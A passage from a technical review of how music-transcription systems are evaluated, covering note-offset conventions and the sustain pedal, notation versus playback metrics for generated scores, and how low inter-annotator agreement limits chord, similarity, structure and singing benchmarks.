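
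The sizes of the gaps between systems matched less well. Listeners preferred the simple neural network to the hand-designed features only about 65% of the time, despite a difference of 25 points in onset-only F1. Individual judgements also agreed with the metric less often when both transcriptions were poor or their scores were close. When listeners had found the choice easy, they always agreed with onset-only F1 if the two scores were more than 50 points apart. If the scores were less than 10 points apart, they went against the metric nearly 40% of the time.

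Ycart and colleagues find this worrying because published improvements are often only a few points. They are also cautious about their own result, because a few errors can greatly change the score of a ten-second excerpt, while researchers usually compare systems over hours of music. Listeners also disagreed with each other more on the close pairs, so no metric could have matched them all.

Of the standard metrics, onset-only F1 agreed best with listeners, and agreement improved when the team widened the tolerance for note starts to between 75 and 150 milliseconds. Note-with-offset F1 did best when the tolerance for note ends was half the note's duration, the loosest setting they tried, but it still agreed with listeners less than onset-only F1 did. They attribute this to piano notes having very salient starts and less clear ends, especially when the notes are long. Pedal extension produces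 long notes, so it tends to put the reference end where listeners have the most trouble hearing one.

The team included the pedal when determining note endings for the standard scores. They left it out when they built new features for errors in the melody and bass, because they wanted these features to be closer to the written music than to the audio. The study stated which definition of a note's end it used for each purpose. The best version of a new metric combining the standard scores with such musical features agreed with confident listeners 89.1% of the time, slightly more often than onset-only F1.

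Note endings still matter. Kim and colleagues retrained the video half of an earlier audio-visual system, and it scored an onset-only F1 of 94.2 with notes that had almost no length. When they also required the correct key release, F1 fell to 21.0. None of the four systems in Ycart and colleagues' listening test had this fault, so a metric could miss it without doing worse in the test. A system trained with onset-only F1 as its reward would gain nothing by holding any note. Ycart and colleagues recommend aiming for a perfect note-with-offset F1 in music education, where a teacher needs every detail of what a student did. The reference would then have to record key releases, because the pedal can hide a student's clumsy touch.

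### A transcription that beat the recorded performance

Wang and colleagues point out that Ycart's listeners compared one synthesised MIDI file with another and never heard an original recording. Simonetta, Avanzini and Ntalampiras (2022) included an original recording in *A Perceptual Measure for Evaluating the Resynthesis of Automatic Music Transcriptions*. They were interested in restoring old recordings by transcribing them and playing the result on a modern instrument. They asked 91 people to rate how well each version of a 20-second excerpt kept the pianist's interpretation, meaning the performance the pianist had in mind.

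Each excerpt had four versions. One used the MIDI that the piano recorded during the performance. Another used a different pianist's performance of the same passage. The other two were automatic transcriptions, one by Onsets and Frames and one by a system that also had access to the score. In the restoration task, listeners compared all four with the real audio recording.

Listeners in a study by Simonetta and colleagues rated the Onsets and Frames transcription above the MIDI recorded from the piano. Under the standard metrics, no transcription can outscore the recorded MIDI, because it is the reference and automatically scores 1. The researchers attribute the listeners' preference to the sustain pedal. The annotations in their software included key releases but no pedal data, so the synthesised notes stopped when the pianist's fingers left the keys. Onsets and Frames doesn't transcribe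 the pedal either, but it was trained on notes lengthened to account for it, so its note durations were closer to those heard in the recording.

Two other tasks support this explanation. Their reference was synthesised from the MIDI without pedal data, and the transcription lost its advantage. A standard F1 that required the right start, end and velocity had an average correlation with the ratings of 0.75 when the reference and the versions used the same virtual piano, 0.66 with two different virtual pianos, and 0.29 with the real recording. These correlations are rough because there were only five excerpts with four versions each, but the drop is in the expected direction.

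The recorded MIDI was accurate for every key, and listeners might well have preferred it if the file had included the pedal messages. The mistake was treating key releases as a complete record of how long the notes lasted. A developer who scored Onsets and Frames against those releases would have marked down the long notes that listeners preferred.

### Touch

Researchers who study piano performance are often interested in articulation, the way a pianist connects or separates notes. In *Towards Musically Informed Evaluation of Piano Transcription Models*, Hu, Marták and colleagues (2024) doubted that the standard scores could show whether a transcription preserves articulation. They took 103 performances of 26 pieces from MAESTRO, about 200 hours of competition recordings made on Disklaviers, and ran three systems on them: Onsets and Frames, the system of Kong and colleagues, and a transformer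 from Google that outputs a transcription as a sequence of events, much as a language model outputs text.

The articulation measure uses the top line of the music as an estimate of the melody. For each pair of neighbouring notes, it divides the time from the end of the first to the start of the second by the time between their starts. The reported score is the correlation between the series of ratios from the reference and the series from the transcription.

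This ratio depends heavily on which end is used. If the next melody note starts 0.5 seconds after our quarter note, the key release gives (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.4, a clear gap, while the sounding end gives (0.5 − 2.0) / 0.5 = −3, a long overlap. Detached and connected notes can look alike once the pedal has lengthened both.

| Measure | Onsets and Frames | Kong and colleagues | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
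| Note-with-offset F1 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Melody articulation | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Frame F1 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The transformer scores higher than Onsets and Frames on note-with-offset F1 (0.80 to 0.77) but clearly lower on melody articulation (0.35 to 0.52). Its higher F1 would therefore have led someone studying touch to pick the worse tool.

Marták, Hu and Widmer (2025) found a likely cause when they tested the same transformer on random notes in *Sound and Music Biases in Deep Music Transcription Models*. The transformer writes the start and end of a note as separate events. If it misses an end, the note stays on until it next outputs an end for that pitch, which can be a long time. The F1 counts such a note as one missed match, whether it stops half a second or half a minute late. In a correlation, a few extremely large values can outweigh the rest. The overlong notes also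 fill many slices with wrong activity, which is consistent with the transformer's low frame F1.

There are reasons to be cautious about the reversal. Hu and colleagues report that neither Google system came close to its published scores in their tests. On the official test pieces in their selection, Onsets and Frames reached a note-with-offset F1 of 0.73, compared with the 0.80 that Kong and colleagues list from the original publication. Kong's system matched its published 0.82, so the scoring procedure was probably not at fault, but the two Google systems may not have been running at their best. Hu and colleagues also did not validate the new measures with a listening test, which they suggest as future work. Kong's system came first on both note-with-offset F1 and melody articulation, so the standard score was enough to identify the best of the three.

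Marták and colleagues also tested whether the scores hold up on another piano. They replayed 20 MAESTRO pieces from MIDI on their own Disklavier and ran five systems on the old and new recordings. Onset-only F1 fell by 2.4 points on average and note-with-offset F1 by 16.0, although the key releases and pedal messages in the MIDI were the same. Much of the fall is presumably because the systems had adapted to the sound of the MAESTRO recordings. But the paper also warns that the effect of a given pedal position varies from one instrument to another, and that "no universal ground truth exists for sustain pedaling behavior". If the dampers on the second piano lifted at a slightly different pedal position, some reference note endings no longer matched the sound, which also lowered the scores.

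### Pedals between up and down

A rule that lengthens notes needs a cutoff for when the pedal counts as down. MIDI stores the pedal's position as a number from 0 to 127, and transcription systems commonly treat 64 and above as on and lower values as off. Kong and colleagues do this and say they leave out techniques such as half-pedalling, where the pianist presses the pedal only part of the way.

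A pianist can shade the sound gradually because real dampers have no such cut-off. *High-Resolution Sustain Pedal Depth Estimation from Piano Audio Across Room Acoustics* (2025) cites acoustic research on part-pedalling that found that the string first vibrates freely, then interacts with the damper, then vibrates freely again. With the cut-off at 64, our quarter note would have a reference end of 0.3 seconds at a steady pedal value of 63 and 2.0 seconds at 64, though the two would probably sound almost the same.

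Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating High-Resolution Piano Sustain Pedal Depth Estimation with Musically Informed Metrics*, trained models to estimate pedal depth as a continuous value. They compared three versions with the same architecture, one trained with on/off labels, one with continuous depth, and one with continuous depth and transcribed notes as an extra input. When they scored each slice of time as on or off, the F1 values were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.94 respectively, so the on/off version seemed nearly as good as the continuous one.

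They then split the pedal curve into pressing, holding and releasing, and the average F1 over these three actions was 0.66, 0.69 and 0.77. They also compared the shape of each cycle from press to release. The on/off version had a contour error of 0.046, against 0.033 for the continuous version and 0.023 with the extra notes. The on/off version mostly produced long, flat plateaus and rarely showed the quick dips and swells that pianists use for colour.

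The team chose these measures because they are closer to how piano teachers talk about pedalling. The measures still depend on settings that somebody picked. For instance, a "press" is a stretch where a line fitted through 19 neighbouring slices rises more steeply than a set threshold, and the team did not ask pianists whether the boundaries fall in the right places.

### Filming the keys

A camera above the keyboard shows when a key is released, whether or not the pedal is down. Kim and colleagues built a system that transcribes piano music from silent video, and they define a note's offset as the physical release of the key, matching the MIDI note-off. They describe the audio convention alongside their own definition, so readers can tell which definition of a note's end each score uses.

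They also changed the scoring rule so that a note's end must fall within the same fixed tolerance as its start, without the allowance of 20% of the duration. A key held for two seconds comes up at as definite a moment as one held for a fifth of a second, so it doesn't need a window of 0.4 seconds on either side. On PianoVAM, a set of filmed practice sessions on a Disklavier, their system had an F1 of 94.7 for starts and 89.5 when the key release also had to be right within 50 milliseconds. Earlier video systems that they retrained on the same data reached at most 55.4 on the stricter score. Comparing the 89.5 with the 82 of an audio system such as Kong's would mean little, because the two scores use different definitions of a note's end, different tolerances and different music.

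*KeyWise* (Chatzigiannis, Panagou and Koziri, 2026) uses the same definition with a much smaller network, which follows each key separately. The network raised the F1 for starts and releases on PianoVAM from 95.5 to 97.0, measured with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds.

Chatzigiannis and colleagues ran into the older convention in PianoYT, a collection of piano videos from YouTube. Nobody had recorded MIDI for those performances, so the dataset's makers produced the labels by running Onsets and Frames on the soundtracks. The labels therefore contain that system's mistakes and its pedal-lengthened notes. A label can still mark a note as on after the video shows that the key has come up. Chatzigiannis and colleagues treat the note ends in PianoYT as unreliable and used only the starts to tune their system there. Many of those ends may be good labels for audio, but a network that learned them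 from video would have to report keys as held down when the video showed that they weren't.

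## Sheet music judged by its symbols and by its sound

Many people who transcribe a recording want a score that a musician can read. A piano teacher, for example, might want a page that looks published. A composer reworking an improvisation might care more that the computer's playback matches the recording. A MusicXML file is supposed to provide both readable notation and faithful playback, so researchers who evaluate these files have to decide which they are measuring.

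### Pages that look alike

Researchers need a reference file to compare a system's page with a published one, and somebody has usually typed that file into a notation program while watching the screen. In *Encoding Matters*, Nápoles, Vigliensoni and Fujinaga (2018) compared three files of the first movement of Beethoven's string quartet Op. 18 No. 1, which different people had entered in Finale, MuseScore and Sibelius. For each instrument, the researchers listed every point where a new note or rest starts, then inspected some of the places where the lists differed.

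In one file, the first violin's opening two notes have a slur where the music needs a tie. A tie joins two notes of the same pitch into one longer sound, while a slur marks notes to be played smoothly. The two curved lines look almost the same in print, but software that reads the slur finds two note starts instead of one. In another file, a tie begins and never ends, and different programs give the note different lengths. For repeated notes, one editor wrote out every note and another used slashes, the standard abbreviation. A viola player would play both versions the same way, but analysis software can count a different number of notes in each.

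Wrong bar lengths caused bigger problems. One bar was a beat short because a half note had lost its dot, and another was too long because of a stray dot, easy to miss among the staccato dots. Such an error can shift everything after it. When Nápoles and colleagues converted the three files to one format, between 45% and 76% of the note and rest starts moved. Converting the same files to a second format moved none of them. A program that compared the shifted files by time from the beginning would therefore report errors through much of the movement, though a reader might see only one odd bar. A single movement can't show how common these problems are, but some of them appeared in more than one file.

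### Edits from one page to another

Martinez-Sevilla and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting what appears on the page, and by measuring positions from the start of each bar. They designed their metric, the OMR Normalized Edit Distance or OMR-NED, for optical music recognition, in which software reads scanned scores. It is based on how many symbols someone would have to delete and insert to turn the system's score into the reference:

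OMR-NED = (I + D) / (N₁ + N₂)

I is the number of insertions, D is the number of deletions, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of symbols in the two scores. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so 0 means identical scores and 100 means nothing matches. Changing a symbol counts as one deletion and one insertion. A plain quarter note has two symbols, its pitch and its note head, and an eighth note has a third for its flag or beam.

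The program matches two notes only if they have the same pitch and the same position in the bar. Suppose the reference has the quarter notes C, D, E and F in one bar of 4/4, and a system writes them as two bars of 2/4. The C and D match. The E and F are now on the first two beats of a new bar, so the program deletes their four symbols and inserts four others. It also replaces the upper 2 of the time signature with a 4. Counting only the notes and the time signature, each score has 10 symbols, and

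OMR-NED = (5 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.50, or 50 on the usual scale.

Both versions can sound identical. OMR-NED is also harsher than the earlier symbol error rate, which counts a change as one edit. In one piano example from Martinez-Sevilla and colleagues, the symbol error rate was 13.0% and OMR-NED was 40.9.

Systems that read page images can have a fairly low OMR-NED. The system in *LEGATO 2* (2026) scored 17.1 on computer-rendered string quartets and 34.2 on piano scores from the online library IMSLP. Systems that start from a recording do much worse, partly because a performance has no visible barlines.

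### Twenty-four ways to make a score

Wang and colleagues evaluated scores made from recordings by their symbols and by their sound. In most current systems, a transcription program turns the recording into MIDI and a converter turns the MIDI into a score. The team combined eight transcription programs with three converters to make 24 pipelines. Two of the converters were music21, a Python library for analysing music, and the MIDI import in MuseScore. The third, referred to below as the learned converter, was a neural network that Beyer and Dai (2024) introduced in *End-to-end Piano Performance-MIDI to Score Conversion with Transformers*.

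The test set had 230 YouTube recordings of 30 pianists playing 23 works by six composers. The team used at most the first three minutes of each recording. They excluded recordings whose scores came from ASAP, a dataset that developers often use for training. To score notation, they added up the edits over all recordings and divided by the total number of symbols, so pieces with more symbols counted more.

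For playback, they used MuseScore to convert each MusicXML file back to MIDI, synthesised it with one fixed set of sounds, and compared the result with the original recording using several automatic measures. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) stretches one recording against the other to find the best alignment, then measures how different the matched moments sound. *Time warp edit distance* (TWED) is similar but also penalises skipped moments and differences in timing. CLEWS, a neural network that other researchers trained to recognise different recordings of the same piece, turns segments of audio into lists of numbers, which the team compared.

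A four-bar excerpt from the finale of Beethoven's Piano Sonata No. 6 shows how far the two kinds of evaluation can diverge. Lower scores are better on both.

| Version | OMR-NED | TWED |
|---|---|---|
| Aria-AMT transcription, learned converter | 49.3 | 1.260 |
| 2021 Google transcription model, MuseScore | 98.1 | 0.322 |

The MuseScore page has almost nothing in common with the published one, yet its playback distance is about a quarter of the other version's. The team picked this excerpt to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how often the conflict occurs.

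### From 3,180 choices to a ranking

A playback measure is useful only if it agrees with what people hear. Wang and colleagues recruited 106 listeners, of whom 88 described themselves as amateur musicians or music majors. In each of 30 trials, a listener heard part of the original recording and two synthesised scores, then chose which score matched the recording better. The researchers told listeners to pay attention to pitch, timing and duration and to ignore sound quality, and did not allow ties.

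Twenty-four pipelines make 276 possible pairs, so the 3,180 judgements amount to only 11 or 12 per pair. The team combined them with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. The model gives each pipeline i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(listener prefers i to j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

With Aria-AMT as the transcription program, the MuseScore version had a strength of 1.89 and the learned converter's version 0.40. The model therefore predicts that listeners would choose the MuseScore version with probability exp(1.89) / (exp(1.89) + exp(0.40)) ≈ 0.82, compared with 0.5 if the two were equally strong.

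A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the researchers fix the sum of the strengths at zero. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model predicts that A will beat C, even when few people compared A with C. To do this, it assumes that a single scale describes everyone's preferences on every piece. If listeners preferred one pipeline for Chopin and another for Bach, the ranking would average those preferences and hide the difference.

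CLEWS ranked the pipelines almost exactly as the listeners did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.971 (1 means the two rankings are identical). TWED reached 0.924 and DTW 0.891. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team used the same listener data to choose the best version of each measure and to calculate the correlations. This hardly matters for CLEWS, since even its worst version reached 0.930. CLEWS costs about 37 cents per thousand comparisons, against $333 for human listeners.

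### The converter decides

MuseScore gave the best playback with all eight transcription programs, according to both CLEWS and the listeners. The learned converter gave the best notation with seven of the eight, and was 0.16 points behind MuseScore with the other. The results for two of the strongest transcription programs are typical:

| Transcription program | Converter | OMR-NED (lower is better) | CLEWS (higher is better) | Listener strength |
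|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria-AMT | Learned | 87.15 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Aria-AMT | MuseScore | 91.12 | 0.84 | 1.89 |
| Aria-AMT | music21 | 96.35 | 0.28 | −0.71 |
| Transkun | Learned | 86.61 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Transkun | MuseScore | 92.61 | 0.82 | 1.45 |
| Transkun | music21 | 96.60 | 0.27 | −1.39 |

The converter can also hide improvements in the transcription program. With music21, all eight OMR-NED scores fell between 96.1 and 96.9, so a developer who improved the MIDI would have seen almost no change in the notation score.

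The published rankings by OMR-NED and by listener preference have a moderate correlation of 0.54 across all 24 pipelines, mostly because the music21 pipelines did badly on both. Among the other 16, the correlation is −0.38, so pipelines that ranked better on OMR-NED tended to rank worse with listeners. A developer who used OMR-NED as a reward would have a reason to switch from MuseScore to the learned converter, and listeners would like the result less.

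The notation advantage is also small in absolute terms. Even the best pipeline, at 86.61, matched only a small share of the symbols in the published scores. The learned converter's pages are closer to the reference than MuseScore's, but both would need heavy correction before a publisher could print them.

The converters had different purposes. Beyer and Dai trained theirs on published scores to produce readable notation. Their converter builds a new sequence of notes instead of keeping every note in the MIDI, so it can, for example, replace a run of alternating notes with a trill sign. MuseScore's import rounds the notes it receives to a rhythmic grid. The *MIDI import* page of its manual describes a setting for human performances that "reduces the accuracy of MIDI-to-score conversion in favor of readability", so its developers had met the same conflict.

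Tempo may explain part of the playback gap. Beyer and Dai list tempo marks among the features that future work could add, and a program that plays a score without one has to set a speed itself. The playback measures fit this explanation. With Transkun, the learned converter's TWED was 82% higher than MuseScore's (0.80 against 0.44), but its DTW, which tolerates differences in speed, was only 9% higher. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the gap would shrink if all the scores had the right tempo. If it did, some of the conflict would come from a missing tempo mark, which a musician could easily add.

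MuseScore was both one of the converters and the program that prepared every score for playback. The team expected this to give it no advantage, because its import and export follow fixed rules and don't share a trained model. Those rules could still make MuseScore better at importing its own files than those from other converters, and repeating the playback with another program would show whether they do.

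### A system without MIDI in the middle

Tamer, Ebert and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Piano Music with Timestamps*, built a system called Rubato that writes the score directly from the audio. Its output is a line of text that gives, for each moment in the music, how far the written rhythm has advanced, which notes start or stop, and when this happens in the recording. An entry might record that an eighth note has passed, C5 stops and D flat 5 starts, at 1.80 seconds. The text therefore records written rhythm and performed timing separately, so neither has to represent the other. It also includes note names, staves and time signatures.

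Few recordings come with all this information, so the team trained Rubato on several tasks at once. It learned when notes start and stop from Disklavier recordings, and it learned notation from digitised scores, which the team turned into more than 2,000 hours of synthetic piano audio.

Wang and colleagues added Rubato to their comparison after the listening study ended. It had an OMR-NED of 72.30, more than 14 points better than the best pipeline, and came sixth on CLEWS. It beat 19 of the 24 pipelines on both measures. The five with better playback all used MuseScore and had OMR-NED scores between 90 and 96. The team concluded that the conflict between notation and playback comes from the pipeline design and isn't inherent to transcription.

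They argue that MIDI leaves out note names, staves and barlines, so the converter has to guess them from key numbers and times. It can either tidy the rhythm for a clean page, which loses the tie to the recording, or stay close to the performed times, which produces awkward rhythms. Rubato can still use the audio while it chooses the notation.

An experiment by Tamer and colleagues supports part of this argument. On 102 recordings for which the piano had also stored exact MIDI, they gave the learned converter that MIDI in place of Transkun's transcription. Its OMR-NED hardly changed (69.3 against 69.1), so transcription errors were not what limited it. Rubato scored 64.3 from the audio alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The learned converter had an advantage because its training data included 98 of the 102 pieces. On a larger set of 1,495 recordings that were in neither system's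 training data, Rubato scored 75.9 and the pipeline 85.2, a clear gap.

Finding the barlines is a large part of the difficulty. When the team gave another system the true start of every bar, its OMR-NED improved from 86.6 to 77.8. In *A Learned Musical-Time Coordinate for Piano Audio-to-Score Transcription*, Wang and Huang (2026) address this by training a system to estimate where each instant of audio falls within its bar.

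The definition of a note's end also affects the sheet music. One version of Transkun ends notes at key release, and another lengthens them for the pedal. When Tamer and colleagues switched from the lengthened notes to key releases without changing the converters, OMR-NED improved by about 1.5 points with both converters they tried.

Rubato does better than most pipelines on both measures, but this may not be because it skips the MIDI step. Its training data and network also differ from theirs, and nobody has trained the same network with a MIDI step in the middle. The two measures still conflict, since a user who cares only about playback would do better with one of the five MuseScore pipelines.

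The figure of 19 also depends on the playback measure. Rubato has the best OMR-NED, so it beats a pipeline on both measures whenever it beats that pipeline on playback. It does so for 19 pipelines with CLEWS or TWED, but only 8 with DTW, where it came 17th of 25. CLEWS is better supported because its scores matched the listeners' judgments more closely, but no listener has judged Rubato. All four people who wrote the Rubato paper also co-wrote the dual evaluation, so a test by another group would be useful.

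### What counts as reading the page well

The largest gap in the evidence concerns notation. Wang and colleagues checked their playback measures against human judgements but did not ask any musicians to read the scores. They acknowledge that OMR-NED may not reflect how much effort a page takes to read or correct. Their results also cover only Western classical piano music.

The symbol count may not track readability closely. A clef and a staccato dot each count as one symbol, though a wrong clef disrupts a pianist far more. Written directions have one symbol per letter, so leaving out the word *Allegro* counts as seven edits, while leaving out a quarter note counts as two. Equivalent notation can also count as an error. Beyer and Dai found that many of the notes other notation metrics counted as missed were trills that their converter had written with a sign and the reference had written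 out in full.

A system could also get a low OMR-NED by recognising the piece and writing out the published score from memory. Tamer and colleagues found signs of this strategy when they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, to transcribe recordings. When it was allowed to reason first, 72% of its answers began by naming a piece and composer. It usually named the wrong ones, and its OMR-NED stayed near 98, but a model with a better memory could score well while ignoring how the pianist played. To check their own system, Rubato, they tested whether its transcripts could help identify other recordings by the same performer. The transcripts did help, and helped more when they included timestamps, so Rubato was not simply reproducing a stored score.

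Researchers can collect human ratings of notation. In *A Metric for Music Notation Transcription Accuracy*, Cogliati and Duan (2017) counted differences in twelve features of a score and used them to predict people's ratings, accounting for 56% of the variation on average. Wang and colleagues preferred OMR-NED, partly because the 2017 study used a small set of ratings and its metric could count one mistake several times. Another alternative, TEDn, compares the nested structure of two MusicXML files. *Transcoda* (2026), which presents a system for reading printed music, uses both OMR-NED and TEDn and reports that TEDn correlates strongly with human evaluation.

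Musicians asked which score is easier to read would also need to hear the recording, or they might choose a tidy page with the wrong rhythm. *DuET* (2026), which presents another MIDI-to-score converter, shows three scores made from the same performance. One stays in 4/4 with simple note values, one switches between 3/4 and 4/8, and one is full of tuplets and broken-up rests. The paper describes the 4/4 score, which its own system produced, as the most readable, but cautions that a simple-looking score may still be inaccurate.

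## One stored answer where trained listeners disagree

Two musicians can write down different chords for the same song, and each can play the song well from their own chords. A chord file normally has room for one label at each moment, so it holds one musician's reading, and the metric counts any other reading as an error. Researchers face the same problem when they store one list of sung notes, one division of a song into sections, or one score for how alike two songs sound.

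*Inter-annotator agreement* is how much people agree when they label the same item independently. In music, it is often low enough to change what a test score means.

### Fifty songs and four sets of chords

A chord is a group of notes that sound together, and musicians name it after its *root*, the note it is built on. For *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music* (2019), Koops, de Haas and colleagues hired four professional musicians, two guitarists and two pianists, to label the chords of 50 pop songs by ear. They asked each musician to imagine playing the song in a band and to choose the chords that best suited their instrument. The songs came from the Billboard dataset, a widely used collection in which each song's labels are a consensus of two other experts.

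On average, two of the musicians gave the same root for 76% of a song's duration. Agreement fell to 54% when the comparison also included sevenths (a common added note) and the lowest note of the chord. Earlier studies had found less disagreement. *DECIBEL* (2020) cites one study that found a 10% discrepancy among five musicians who labelled 20 songs, and another in which trained annotators could differ on over 15% of a song.

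Rick James's "Super Freak" shows how such differences arise. The falling bass guitar riff suggests D, while the piano part suggests A. At one point a guitarist wrote a D power chord and a pianist wrote A minor, and a published score marks the riff "no chord". In other songs, a guitarist holds one chord while the bass moves down through its notes. One annotator may give the whole passage a single label while another writes a new label for each bass note, and Koops and colleagues consider neither objectively wrong.

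The musicians agreed with each other far more than chance would predict. Poltronieri, Serra and Rocamora (2025), in *From Discord to Harmony*, compared the dataset with random chord sequences built from the same vocabulary. Agreement on roots was 0.757 for the musicians and 0.145 for the random labels. When chords had to match in full, including chords of four or more notes, the musicians agreed only 57% of the time. Their similarity was 0.786 on a measure that gives credit for shared notes, so people who chose different labels had usually chosen related chords. *Explaining harmonic inter-annotator disagreement* (2020) accounts for 66% of the dataset using a chord's notes alone, and 82% using its role in the key as well. Some of the musicians may therefore have heard the same harmonic role and given it different names.

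Koops and colleagues then compared the musicians with the best programs in the 2017 round of MIREX, an annual evaluation of music-analysis software. The programs' scores come from two Billboard test sets that overlap with the 50 songs.

| Detail compared | Musicians with each other | Musicians with Billboard labels | Best program, 2012 set | Best program, 2013 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
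| Major or minor | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Sevenths | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Sevenths and lowest note | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

They call human agreement a "subjectivity ceiling" and conclude that the programs have begun to overfit to one subjective set of labels. The gap is clear for simple labels. For sevenths there is little or no gap, and on the 2013 set the best program matched the Billboard labels less often than the musicians did.

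### What a score above human agreement can show

Suppose experts A and B label 100 chords and agree on 70. If a test uses A's labels as its reference, B scores 0.70. A system that scores 0.85 matches A better than B does. It may have learned A's habits, such as leaving out sevenths, from other songs A labelled. If developers used A's labels as a reward, they would train the system to pick up more of these habits.

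For this inference to hold, the experts and the system must label the same songs under the same instructions and be compared using the same metric. The experts must be equally competent, and their labels must differ because of interpretation rather than careless mistakes. The system also needs some way to learn A's habits, usually training labels from A or from people with similar conventions.

Random mistakes by experts can by themselves make a system agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other. If every chord has one right label and two experts each label 90% of chords correctly, with mistakes at random, they will agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of chords, because they will rarely make the same mistake. A system that is always right will score 90% against either expert without having learned anyone's labeling habits.

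The inference can also fail when every difference is a matter of interpretation. Three systems could take the test with the 100 chords:

| System | Agreed chords it matches | Disputed chords where it sides with A | Disputed chords where it sides with B | Score against A | Score against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Leans towards A | 60 | 25 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
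| Sides with each equally | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last two have the same score against A, and only B's labels can tell them apart. There is still a limit on how well a system can do against both experts. A single answer can match both on an agreed chord but only one of them on a disputed chord. If s_A and s_B are the scores against A and B, then

s_A + s_B ≤ 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a

The average of the two scores therefore cannot exceed (1 + a)/2, which is 0.85 here. A system that scores between 0.70 and 0.85 against A could score equally well against B. A system that scores above 0.85 against A must score lower against B. For example, if it scores 0.95 against A, it can score at most 0.75 against B.

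By this reasoning, the chord results are suggestive but not conclusive. The musicians matched the Billboard major and minor labels 77% of the time. If that figure held for the whole test set, a program that scored 0.86 against Billboard could score as high as 1 + 0.77 − 0.86 = 0.91 against a new musician. A more direct test would be to run the programs on the 50 songs and score them against each of the four musicians. Koops and colleagues would have much stronger evidence if the programs' scores fell well below 0.86.

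### Songs that "sound similar"

MIREX also ran a contest for programs that find similar songs. In 2006, six programs each picked five songs for each of 60 query songs, and three people rated every pair from 0 to 10 for how similar the songs sounded. The organisers did not say whether to judge similarity by rhythm, melody, mood or something else. In *On inter-rater agreement in audio music similarity*, Flexer (2014) found correlations of only 0.37 to 0.43 between the raters. When one person gave a pair at least 9, the other two gave it 6.54 on average.

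Flexer treated 6.54 out of 10 as the highest average score that a program could reach. The best program in 2006 scored 4.30. The 2009 winner scored 64.58 out of 100, which was not statistically different from that limit, and no program did better in later contests. From 2007 the organisers used only one rater per pair, so nobody could check whether agreement between raters had changed.

In *The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity*, Flexer and Grill (2016) defended the limit but also found evidence that programs had not reached it. The 2009 winner entered every contest through 2014. Its pooled average was about nine points below its 2009 score and significantly below the limit, so the 2009 score may have been high by chance.

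The limit is also less firm than it looks. It comes from pairs that at least one person rated very highly, and some of those ratings were probably unusually generous. A program could beat 6.54 by finding pairs that all three people would rate 9. Low agreement makes such pairs harder to find, but it doesn't rule them out.

Even one person's rating can change. Flexer, Lallai and Rašl (2021) asked people of similar age and musical background to rate the similarity of pairs of songs, then repeated the test two weeks later. *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation* reports that participants agreed with their own earlier ratings more than with other people's, but that mood affected their consistency. Agreement was lower when all the songs came from one genre, probably because participants could no longer rely on genre to judge similarity. A file with one score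 per pair cannot show that the same person might have given a different score on another day.

### Where a section starts and how many notes a singer sang

The question is better defined for song structure. SALAMI is a collection of recordings in which annotators followed a detailed written guide to mark sections, such as verses and choruses, at a coarse and a fine level of detail. Many recordings have two independent annotations. Flexer and Grill scored one annotator's boundaries against the other's on 676 recordings and compared these scores with those of MIREX programs. The best program in 2015 was still significantly worse than the human annotators overall. On classical and world music, the difference was not significant when boundaries had to fall within half a second. Annotators also agreed least on this music, so the difference was smaller partly because the human scores were lower.

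Human agreement also needs a lower baseline for comparison. With a tolerance of three seconds, a program that ignores the music and marks a boundary every six seconds gets an F1 of 0.386, because every real boundary lies within three seconds of one of its marks.

Singing raises the more basic question of what counts as a note, because a singer can slide between pitches or decorate a syllable. For *vocadito*, Bittner, Pasalo and colleagues (2021) collected 40 short recordings of solo singing and had two musicians each annotate every recording with the notes they would play to reproduce it on a piano. One wrote ornaments as separate notes, and the other merged them into longer ones. In one recording, the first heard two notes on the word "and" where the second heard one. They also disagreed about whether a quiet ornament at the end of "I" was part of the note, and whether "had" began with the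 consonant or with the pitch.

The F1 between the two musicians averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.88 across the recordings. Ignoring note ends raised the average only to 0.74. Both musicians had started by correcting a draft from the same software, which probably made their answers more similar. A program that reproduced the first musician's notes perfectly would average only 0.64 against the second's.

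### Two vocal coaches

Experts can disagree even more when they give a grade instead of a label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted software that could assess karaoke singers as a teacher would. For *Singing Timbre Popularity Assessment Based on Multimodal Large Foundation Model*, they asked two professional vocal coaches to score the same 30 performances from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

| Quality | Identical scores | Scores at most one point apart |
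|---|---|---|
| Breath control | 43.7% | 80% |
| Timbre (the colour of the voice) | 37.5% | 70% |
| Emotional expression | 28.1% | 83% |
| Vocal technique | 35.2% | 90% |

Two people choosing evenly at random among the five scores would match 20% of the time and be at most one point apart 52% of the time. The coaches agreed more often than that, but they seldom gave the same score on emotional expression. The exact figures need some caution because the sample is small and none of the percentages for identical scores corresponds to a whole number of performances out of 30.

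The team also trained a model on both coaches' scores and found that its scores were closer to the first coach's than the second coach's were. They took this as strong evidence that no single correct score exists, but averaging could also explain it. If one coach gives a 2 and the other a 4, a model that predicts 3 is one point from each, while the coaches are two points apart. The coaches' disagreement is better evidence for the team's view than the model's result is.

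### Keeping more than one answer

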